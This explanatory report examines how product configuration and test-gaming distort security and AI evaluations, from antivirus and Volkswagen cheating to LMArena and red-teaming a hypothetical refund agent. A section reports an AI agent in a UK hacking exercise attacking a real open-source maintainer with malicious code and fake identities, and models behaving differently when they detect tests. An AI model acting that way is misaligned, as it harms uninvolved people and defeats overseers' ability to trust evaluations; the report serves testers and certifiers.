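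The explanation closest to the vendors' own statements is that taking part uses a lot of resources. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that it requires a lot of staff and time, and also thought the test had become too difficult. Clancy said that MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". Vishal Santharam of ManageEngine, a vendor that planned to enter in 2026, said the alert counts introduced in 2024 and the cloud systems added in 2025 were particular challenges.

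Others in the industry doubted the test was worth the effort. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called it "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity rather than real improvements. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, described it as a distraction from building better products.

Clancy also admitted that consultation with vendors had weakened. MITRE used to hold an annual forum where vendors helped set the objectives of the next test, but it had lapsed over the previous couple of years. Vendors may have been less willing to accept stricter rules they had not discussed.

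The record cannot show which of these reasons mattered most, because the test became harder, more expensive and less consultative at about the same time. The reasons also overlap, since a harder test takes more engineers to prepare for, and a vendor will resent that expense more if it no longer expects good publicity.

The companies' past results are only weak evidence of why they left. If difficulty drove vendors away, the weakest should have left first, but Palo Alto Networks left after two rounds of what it described as perfect technique-level detection. A vendor with that result can't improve on it and may do worse next time, which fits the explanation about publicity better. But the reason the company gave, about its engineers, may also be the true one. SentinelOne (2025) praised the evaluations when it withdrew, writing that "Done right, nothing has come close". This may reflect dissatisfaction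 with how MITRE was running them, or just politeness.

It is also unclear how far the measures against unrealistic settings contributed. Vendors knew about them before signing up for the 2024 round, in which the number of participants fell by a third. That timing would fit if some vendors disliked having their false alarms counted. However, individual vendors had their own reasons for staying away. CrowdStrike missed the 2024 round and returned in 2025. An anonymous Reddit user who claimed to work there suggested that testing had been due shortly after a faulty CrowdStrike update caused a global outage in July 2024.

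### The 2026 round and a rival test

Clancy said in September 2025 that MITRE was already working to revive the vendor forum for 2026. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, an article on MITRE's website, Trifiletti invited contributors to join forums and advisory councils that would help shape the next test's design, objectives and metrics. In February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK programme, which includes the evaluations. MITRE lists a senior security officer from Microsoft, one of the companies that had withdrawn, as a member of the council. It is less clear whether the vendor forum has met again.

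At least one company, Field Effect (2026), which monitors its customers' networks for attacks, announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations without "scenario-specific adjustments". MITRE has also run separate evaluations for managed services like Field Effect's, and the announcement does not specify whether it meant those or the enterprise evaluations. Results from a 2026 enterprise round did not appear to be public by early December, but this alone does not suggest trouble, since MITRE released the 2025 results on 10 December.

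Vendors can also choose PIVOT, a test run by the British company SE Labs. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined. Testing began in July 2026, and SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence.

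Palo Alto Networks' decision to join PIVOT suggests that it was still willing to enter difficult public tests. It may have had more engineers to spare by 2026, or PIVOT may need fewer. PIVOT is not obviously easier than MITRE's test. SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility of Tactics* states that the threat groups stay secret until testing is complete, so vendors can't tune their products to a particular attacker as easily as they can for MITRE. However, SE Labs first ran a private pilot with at least six vendors, including Palo Alto Networks, and says their feedback is shaping the public test.

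### What a voluntary tester can demand

MITRE has few ways to make a vendor accept an unwelcome rule, because a vendor that leaves loses only publicity. Leaving also becomes easier as others leave, because a well-known vendor's absence is much less conspicuous to buyers when 11 vendors take part than when 30 do. A certifier has more power if customers insist on its certificate, since a vendor that leaves then loses sales. That advantage shrinks if customers will accept a certificate from a competing scheme with looser rules.

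Vendors may find it easier to accept a demand that results be published from both before and after a configuration change. The tester does not have to forbid the change or persuade the vendor which settings are fair, and the vendor can still show what its product does when properly set up. The first result is closer to what buyers will get on the day of installation, and the gap between the two roughly shows how much tuning the product needs. But buyers can achieve the second result only if the vendor ships the change to everyone or explains how to reproduce it.

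The second result also needs more careful testing than a repeat of the missed attack. After a change to the refund agent, a tester should send several hundred honest claims as well as new variants of the fraud, because an agent that refuses every refund would stop all the fraud but be useless to the shop.

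## Cases where the tested version was not the one customers used

MITRE's readers could see which detections appeared only after a vendor had changed its settings, but readers of other tests have had less warning. Vendors have submitted products with different default settings from those customers received, sold products that recognised the test, obtained a rating for a configuration few customers would use, and entered a special variant unavailable to customers. The best-documented cases involve antivirus software, diesel cars, an operating system and a chatbot. None involved red-teaming an AI agent for a certificate, but an agent's vendor could do any of these things.

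### Qihoo 360 and its default settings

Qihoo 360 was China's largest security vendor in 2015, with 509 million monthly users of its PC products. Its antivirus software contained several engines for detecting malicious files, including QVM, which Qihoo had written itself, and one licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender. Users could switch between engines, but most people never change such settings, so testing laboratories usually insist on the defaults.

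On 30 April 2015 three laboratories, in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom, revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo that year. Their joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, reported that every product Qihoo submitted had the Bitdefender engine turned on and QVM turned off. As far as the laboratories could determine, the versions in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings, which gave considerably weaker protection and probably more false alarms. Qihoo also confirmed that it had directed online lookups from the test copies to servers closer to the laboratories.

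The laboratories apparently did not discover this themselves. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) cites sources who said that the investigation followed an anonymous article of 20 April. The article appeared on a publishing platform owned by Baidu, a Qihoo competitor. The scores might have raised suspicion earlier. *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* (Tom's Guide) reports that Qihoo had climbed from the middle ranks to tie for first with Kaspersky and Bitdefender itself in AV-TEST's latest Windows 8.1 test.

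Qihoo replied that the configuration "had been explicitly declared upon submission of the tests" and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said it left the Bitdefender engine off by default because most of its users had less powerful devices, a constraint that did not apply in a laboratory. It also argued that Western laboratories classed as malware many add-ons that were legitimate in China, and that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign tests. The company then announced it would leave the tests.

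The two accounts of the declaration conflict, since the laboratories reported getting a clear answer about the engines only after several requests. But at least one laboratory knew that the choice of engine mattered. AV-TEST's list of certificates includes one from December 2014 for "360 AntiVirus (QVM)". If the laboratories' finding also applied to that product, the certificate named an engine that was switched off. The submission forms would show which account is right. Even if Qihoo's is, the company had told only the testers, and people choosing an antivirus product from the rankings would not have known.

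Qihoo's point about local conditions has some merit. The company openly used the Bitdefender engine in a separate product for the global market, so the test results may have been a fair guide for some users abroad. They were a poor guide for most users in China, whose configuration differed from the one tested.

Computerworld reports that the laboratories had accepted copies from Qihoo because its software was not widely available outside China. A colleague or contractor in Beijing could have obtained and installed the product as a customer would, at little cost, and the laboratories could then have compared its settings with those of the submitted copy. Downloading it from Qihoo's website might not have been enough, because the investigators found the test settings even in versions on apparently public pages.

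AV-TEST's later certificates showed more clearly which engines it had tested. Its August 2015 certificate is for "360 AntiVirus (BD+QVM)", and in October 2017 it issued separate certificates for the default engine and for Bitdefender combined with a third engine, Avira. AVLab (2026), a foundation that tests security software, also lets a vendor ask for stricter settings than the default, but it reports the change in its test summary, much as MITRE labels detections that followed a configuration change.

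### Tencent and Volkswagen: products that recognised the test

During the investigation, Qihoo accused Baidu and Tencent of submitting special versions too. The laboratories found markers containing the names of test laboratories in both companies' products, and similar markers in Qihoo's. They accepted Baidu's and Tencent's explanations because they found no evidence of a significant advantage in the protection tests. Within days, however, they caught Tencent cheating in a different test, which measured how much antivirus products slow a computer down.

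In iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, said that the speed of Tencent's product had improved suspiciously from one month to the next. AV-TEST found that the product skipped its scan for any program whose file name matched that of a program used in the tests, such as Acrobat Reader. Tencent updated the list of skipped names each month with exactly the programs that AV-TEST was about to use. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, the product became much slower.

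In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin suggested that Tencent kept up with the changes by using data its software sent back from every installation. The shortcut was also dangerous because an attacker could have hidden malware by giving it one of the listed names. All three laboratories withdrew Tencent's awards for 2015.

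Unlike Qihoo, Tencent also put the altered software in its public versions, so a laboratory that compared a customer's copy with the one it had tested would have found no difference. The product behaved differently only when it encountered the test tools. Renaming those tools before each test would have taken almost no effort and should not affect the results of a product that wasn't built to recognize them.

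Volkswagen did the same on a much larger scale. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds. Around 2006, Volkswagen engineers realised that a new diesel engine could not both satisfy customers and meet stricter American limits, so they planned software that would cheat the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. The EPA's notice of violation lists the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, among the clues the software used. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal standard.

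The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, commissioned the road tests that exposed the gap. Researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars. In the results, published in 2014, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions standard by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests on rollers in a Californian government laboratory.

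Volkswagen told regulators that the results were due to technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. Prosecutors allege, in an account reproduced by DieselNet, that engineers explained the software to two senior managers in 2012 and that both encouraged further concealment. They also allege that the conspirators refined the software in 2014, the year of the road results.

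Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. In January 2017 the Justice Department announced a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and a $1.5 billion civil settlement (*Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). The department had also indicted six executives and employees, and an outside monitor was to oversee the company.

American rules already required manufacturers to declare software that reduced emissions controls, but Volkswagen did not declare its software. Regulators could not have caught the company by testing customers' cars on the same rollers. They needed to change the test, for example by turning the steering wheel, altering the sequence of speeds or driving the car on a road. In the week after the scandal broke, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA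 sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

The refund agent's vendor could write a similar rule, such as one that sends every refund to a human whenever the shop's name contains "demo" or all the orders date from the same week. A tester could look for such a rule by repeating some attacks from an ordinary shop's account with realistic names and order histories. Even without such a rule, some AI models notice that they are being tested, which makes the problem harder.

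### Windows NT and a rating without a network

In July 1995 the National Computer Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency, gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 a C2 security rating. C2 was one of the lower grades in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. A C2 system had to identify each user, let owners control access to their files and keep a record of security-related events. The rating mattered commercially because US government policy called for C2 protection on many of the computers agencies bought.

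The evaluators had examined Windows NT on a few specified computers with no network connection, but Microsoft sold the system largely for use on networks, and the server edition had little purpose without one. An agency that connected its computers was therefore running a configuration that nobody had evaluated. It might still have been secure, since the features the evaluators had examined continued to work, but a network gave attackers ways in that a standalone computer does not have.

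The evaluators' report described the tested configuration, so nobody needed an investigation to find how it differed from what customers used. But buyers and journalists tended to shorten the result to "Windows NT is C2", and critics spent much of the late 1990s explaining what this left out. They also pointed out that the rating applied to one version with a particular set of updates, while Microsoft had moved on to version 3.51 before the rating was announced.

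Microsoft could argue that it had followed the scheme's rules. The Orange Book dealt with individual computer systems, and the government had published a separate interpretation for networks in 1987. Microsoft also supplied a tool that administrators could use to compare a computer's settings with those required for C2. The company kept its rating and paid no penalties. Windows NT 4.0 received a C2 rating that included networking in late 1999, more than three years after its release and weeks before Windows 2000 went on sale.

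The evaluators knew from the start that the system was being tested without a network, so they did not need a better technical test to discover it. They could have asked Microsoft what share of customers would run the system that way, and put "without a network" in the name of the rating, since a narrow rating can still be useful if readers know its limits. They could also have declined to rate a server that nobody would use as tested, although that would have left buyers with no independent evidence.

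A certifier could create the same misunderstanding with the refund agent by testing it with the payment tool disconnected. The report might disclose this on page 12 while the badge on the vendor's website gave only the product's name. *Vendor Security Assessment*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for buyers of network equipment, sets a stricter rule. Buyers may rely on outside evidence only if it applies to the same hardware and code that they use and they can repeat the checks. Under the guidance, someone should also have repeated a random selection of the checks.

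### Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an AI model that anyone could download. Its publicity featured a score that put Maverick second on the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena). But that score came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version tuned for conversation that users could not download.

Users noticed that the two versions wrote differently. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head contests, and The Decoder reports that its answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. This style can win votes when people choose between two anonymous answers, but a business that wants short, plain replies may dislike it. LMArena also tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,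 according to AINews.

Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many variants and had labelled this one experimental. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the name was correct and that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta's launch announcement also described the high-scoring model as an experimental chat version. However, readers could easily take "experimental" to mean an early copy of the released model, and would have to look closely to learn that it was a different one.

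LMArena mostly blamed Meta but also changed its own rules. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Meta lost the favourable ranking and some credibility, but paid no fine. LMArena could have avoided the episode by asking before it published the score whether the public would get the same model. It could also have sent the same few hundred prompts to both versions as soon as Meta released the downloadable one.

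Three weeks later, Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had also had unusually wide choice over what to enter. They counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard over three months, and they found none from academic laboratories. They also noted that LMArena did not guarantee that a listed model matched the one the developer offered to the public.

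Arena's operators disputed several of these findings, replying that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as their systems could handle. They also objected to the estimates of how much a developer could gain, which they said depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. The simulated gains reported by Singh and colleagues are inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

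The operators are right that a simulation cannot establish the real gain, and that new votes correct a score that was high by luck. But the corrected score describes only the version tested, as do the results of fresh attacks on a vendor's best configuration. Even with another 100,000 votes on the experimental Maverick, users would have learned little about the model they could download. The operators also argued that it is good to help developers find their best variant, which is true if the developer then releases that variant.

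The rules have since become stricter. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 marked a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires developers who want a score listed at launch, before the model is generally available, to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

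The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep that requirement. They also treat the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary, however many variants the developer tried. They omit a sentence in the April version that let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for testing, but they do not forbid the practice. Developers may still test several variants in private and see the results, so Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendations, which were to publish every score and to limit each developer to a few variants, such as three at a time.

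Arena also has more reason to keep developers happy than it had in 2025. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, reports that Arena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. Arena now also ranks models on whether they take unrequested actions or falsely claim to have finished a task. A specially tuned variant could therefore mislead buyers about a model's honesty as well as its style.

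### Different remedies for concealment and overlooked disclosure

Volkswagen and Tencent concealed what their products did. The evaluators of Windows NT disclosed the configuration, but readers overlooked it. Meta's case lies between these, because it used an accurate label that most readers would misunderstand. Qihoo's case depends on whether it really declared its settings, and even if it did, the public was not told.

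To counter concealment, a tester needs checks that the vendor cannot predict and penalties that outweigh the gain. More paperwork achieves little, since a vendor that hides software from a regulator will also sign a false statement. But a signed statement makes it easier to punish the vendor later and removes the excuse that the rules were unclear.

When customers overlook a limit that the vendor disclosed, the remedy is clearer reporting. The certifier can put the most important limits next to the product's name, as AV-TEST did with Qihoo's engines, and require the vendor to repeat them in its advertising. For the refund agent, "tested with input filter on" would fit on a badge. Heavily penalizing vendors for limits they had openly declared would lead them to declare less.

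No single check would have worked in every case:

| Check before publishing a result | Would probably have exposed | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the product as a customer would and compare it with the test copy | Qihoo; Maverick, once Meta had released it | Tencent and Volkswagen, whose customers had the same software |
| Change details that should not affect the result, such as file names or the driving route | Tencent; Volkswagen | Qihoo and Maverick, which did not need to recognise the test |
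| Require written confirmation that the tested and released versions match | Maverick, if Meta had answered accurately | Volkswagen, which withheld information it had to declare |
| Ask how many customers use the tested configuration | Windows NT | Any vendor willing to give a false figure |

The first two checks suit a red team well, because it already behaves like a customer and varies its methods. Both can take little work. For the refund agent, a tester could open an account under another name, accept the default settings and rerun 50 of the attacks from the main test. A clear difference in the results would justify delaying the certificate until the vendor had explained it.

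### How common the practice is

These cases became public partly by chance. An anonymous author wrote about Qihoo on a competitor's platform, researchers happened to choose two Volkswagens, and Meta's users could compare two versions side by side. Vendors that hid their changes better, or whose customers checked less closely, would not appear in the record. The five well-known cases could therefore be nearly all that occurred or a tiny fraction.

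Investigations that begin with an accusation do not show how common mismatches are either. The antivirus laboratories examined three Chinese companies in the spring of 2015 because somebody had accused them, and punished two. A certifier would learn more by checking a random sample of certified products against the tested configurations. If it checked 60 and found no mismatch, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of its certified products had a mismatch that its checks could detect.

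## How configuration changes an AI test result, and how a tester can contest it

Changing an AI product's settings can greatly change its behavior, even if the model stays the same and the vendor hides nothing. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers varied how long a model could reason, how many times in a row it had to succeed, what its memory contained and whether its safeguards were on. Some of these changes moved the results by tens of percentage points. None of the experiments led to a certificate, but a tester can use them to decide which settings to ask about before accepting a vendor's configuration.

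### One model at different settings

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 models questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and put every question to every model six times. They allowed no tools and gave no standing instructions, so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it.

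Developers usually quote the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 per cent on a single try and 63.0 per cent on the stricter measure. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 and 92.4 per cent, so the gap between the two models grew from less than 7 points to 29. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

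The same arithmetic helps attackers, because they need only one success. If the refund agent resists 99.9 per cent of attempts, it has an 18 per cent chance of paying out at least once in 200 independent attempts. At 99.5 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent. Agents with these two rates would look almost identical in a test of 50 attacks.

The researchers also changed how much reasoning a model did before it answered. These are the scores for 16 correct answers in a row:

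| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8.0% (none at all) | 44.7% |

Other models hardly changed; Gemini 4 Neon, for example, did about equally well at its lowest and highest settings. The effect also depended on the type of question. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on questions about pictures. A tester who had tried only the picture questions would have concluded that the setting made little difference.

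The exam is a limited guide to certification because its questions contain no attacks. It also includes only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so its error rates do not describe ordinary use. More reasoning might not make the refund agent harder to trick. But reasoning costs money, and a vendor could reduce it the week after a test without changing the model's name. The tester should therefore record the reasoning setting and run some of the attacks at the cheapest level the vendor is likely to use.

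### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block help with hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise.

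Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. It went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

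Several parts of the set-up may have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means, although some agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI did not change these conditions one at a time, so the July runs cannot show how much each one mattered.

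AISI later replayed the worst run under controlled conditions, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a long task fills up a model's memory, an agent's harness commonly replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 clarifications which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access produced the responses to the model's actions. Each model did 225 runs, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

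Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run. But when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A tester therefore cannot interview the agent instead of attacking it. The refund agent might correctly say that it must never pay on a forged approval, then pay on one at the end of a long complaint. In the replays, adding one short section of text cut the attack rate from 100 to 12 per cent, though with only 25 runs the true rate with that section could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. If a vendor relies on such an instruction, the tester should record its exact wording and find out whether customers can edit it.

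The replays did not reproduce July exactly. The original summary had wrongly described real people with words such as "persona", which the researchers replaced with neutral terms in all their runs. The gap between the models' answers and actions also depended on the question. Several models seemed inconsistent when asked whether the attack would harm someone, but much less so when asked whether the maintainer was real.

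To find out whether the behaviour was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 new simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Some of the low figures may depend on the configuration. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, but the harness made no further summaries during the run. Opus 4.8 filled its memory before the end of the exercise in 153 of 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often with a harness that let it continue. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than the harm it would do. If a customer's configuration removed those obstacles, for example by giving the agent ready-made accounts, a rate of zero might rise.

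### When a model notices the test

A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. The test will exaggerate the danger if signs of a simulation lead the model to do things it would avoid in real life, and understate the danger if signs that its behavior is being checked lead it to behave unusually well.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects in the models' written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true, so its 32 per cent attack rate is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible conduct test in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified one. Later Anthropic models attacked much less often and suspected a conduct test much more often. The researchers could not tell whether those models had become safer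 or better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The same doubt applies to more reassuring results. In a separate evaluation, AISI found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

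A vendor might dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model thought the situation was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to accept that excuse too easily. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, although many human programmers have such files. OpenAI has also found signs, in 0.76 per cent of its internal, real-world traffic, that models believed they were in a simulation. A refund agent that made the same mistake could give away real money.

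A tester can measure this effect by running the same attacks in two shops that differ only in how artificial they look. One might have 20 orders, all placed on the same day by customers called "Test User", and the other a realistic history. Suppose 8 of 400 attacks succeed in the artificial shop and 20 of 400 in the realistic one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50, so the tester should rely on the realistic shop. This comparison doesn't require access to the model's reasoning, which even the vendor may lack if it rents the model.

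### When to switch the safeguards off

AISI had a good reason to turn the classifiers off in July. It wanted to know the most the models could do, and a filter can hide an ability without removing it. An attacker may find a way round the filter or steal a copy of the model that has none, so a test with the safeguards on could give false comfort about the models' abilities. AISI also stressed that its conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public", so nine bad runs in 43 is not an estimate of the rate ordinary users would see.

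Safeguards can greatly change a test result. In an experiment that Anthropic published in early 2025, added filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a certificate that gave either one without saying whether the filters were on would mislead readers who ran the model in the other configuration.

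| Question | Safeguards during the test | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm could the model do if every filter failed? | Off | How often customers would see that harm |
| How much protection does the filter add? | The same attacks with it on and off | How many customers use it |
| Is the product safe as customers run it? | As each large group of customers has them | What happens after a customer changes a setting |

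A certifier mainly needs the answer to the last question. A test would be unfair to the vendor if it turned off a safeguard that no customer can turn off, unless the report presents the result as a test of what happens when the safeguard fails. It would also be unfair to customers if it left on a safeguard that many of them turn off.

People sometimes use the version without safeguards. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers without the classifiers built into its general-release model, Fable 5. AISI described the configurations it tested as not commercially available. Both statements may be accurate, since supplying a few invited customers is different from selling to the public. But for the invited customers, a test with the classifiers off may be more relevant than one with them on.

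### The refund agent with and without its filter

Suppose a tester sends the refund agent 5,000 attacks, the same number as the scenarios in AIUC-1's library, with its input filter on, and none succeeds. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is then about 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06 per cent.

The tester then learns that 20 per cent of the agent's traffic comes from shops that have switched the filter off. In that configuration, 10 of 200 attacks succeed, or 5 per cent. Even if no attack ever succeeds with the filter on, the overall rate is

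0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 per cent = 1 per cent

That is about 17 times the upper bound from the first test. The vendor could truthfully advertise 5,000 failed attacks while 1 in 100 attacks was succeeding across its customers.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The attacks in both tests are independent and typical of what fraudsters would send.
- Fraudsters spread their attacks in proportion to traffic, so 20 per cent of attacks reach shops without the filter.
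- Attackers do not adapt to what they learn.
- The 200 attacks give an accurate rate. In fact, 10 successes in 200 are consistent with a true rate between about 2.4 and 9 per cent, which would make the overall rate roughly 8 to 30 times the bound.

The assumption about adaptation is the least realistic. A fraudster can find out whether a shop uses the filter by sending one suspicious message and seeing whether the agent replies. If fraudsters then directed 80 per cent of their attacks at unfiltered shops, the overall success rate would rise to 4 per cent even if the attacks got no better.

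The risk also differs between shops in a way the average doesn't show. A shop that receives 100 fraudulent requests a month should expect about five wrong refunds each month without the filter, but at most about one every 17 months with it. The owner of a shop without the filter needs the 5 per cent figure far more than any average.

Even rare configurations can matter. If only 1.2 per cent of attacks reached unfiltered shops, those attacks alone would produce an overall rate of 0.06 per cent, equal to the upper bound from the main test. Even if all 200 attacks on the unfiltered agent had failed, the test was so small that the upper bound for that configuration would still be 1.5 per cent. With a fifth of the traffic, that configuration could contribute 0.3 per cent to the overall rate, five times the original bound.

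### Rules from antivirus testing and banking

Antivirus companies and testing laboratories have argued about test settings for years and have written rules for handling these disputes. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) comes from an industry body whose working group included Microsoft, Kaspersky, Palo Alto Networks and two laboratories. The standard defines a "golden sample" as a version of a product designed to do particularly well in a test and not distributed to the broader user base.

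Under the standard, a tester has to send vendors its test plan between five business days and two months before the test starts. Vendors can publish comments on the plan and the results. The tester may also run a dispute process, showing vendors the evidence on their products and letting them challenge its findings. AMTSO confirms that a test followed these rules, but not that its results are accurate.

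Disputes can improve a test without overturning its results. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes a test of 21 vendors' products in which nine vendors gave feedback. They disputed 38 malware samples, and the laboratory accepted 25 of the objections, but none affected the rankings. The laboratory rejects claims that clearly malicious files are clean. Readers also need to know which vendors were able to dispute their results, and an AMTSO review criticised one tester for not showing this.

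These rules mostly protect the vendor from the tester. AMTSO has called tests unfair if vendors cannot comment or check that their product is properly configured, but it also supports a tester's right to test any available product. An antivirus laboratory can usually buy the product, whereas a red team in a certification often depends on the vendor for access. The red team therefore needs the same rights against the vendor: early notice of the configuration, a chance to check it against what customers run, and a published comment if they disagree.

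European banking law offers a stronger model. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms selected by their supervisors to undergo a simulated attack, normally at least every three years. The testers must attack the live systems behind the firm's critical functions, including relevant systems run by suppliers. The firm proposes which functions to cover, but the authorities must validate the scope. Only a small control team at the firm knows about the test, so the staff who defend its systems cannot prepare for it. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks.

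A firm under DORA usually hires and pays its own testers, but it cannot choose an easy target for them without the authorities' agreement. It then receives an attestation that the test followed the rules, which does not certify that its systems are secure. DORA does not require a seller of refund agents to undergo such a test, but a certification scheme could copy its rules that testers attack the system actually in use and that someone other than the vendor approves the scope.

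### Contesting the configuration step by step

The tester should begin by asking for a list of deployed configurations with the share of traffic that each one handles. A share of customers is less useful, because ten large shops may process more refunds than a thousand small ones. The vendor should be able to produce the figures from its settings database. If AMTSO's timetable applied in both directions, the list would arrive at least five business days before the test. For the refund agent, it might look like this, with invented figures:

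| Configuration | Share of traffic | Reason to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on, $20 refund ceiling | 30% | The default |
| Filter on, $100 ceiling | 50% | The commonest |
| Filter off, $100 ceiling | 19% | Large share and less protection |
| Filter off, $500 ceiling, no human approval | 1% | The weakest the vendor permits |

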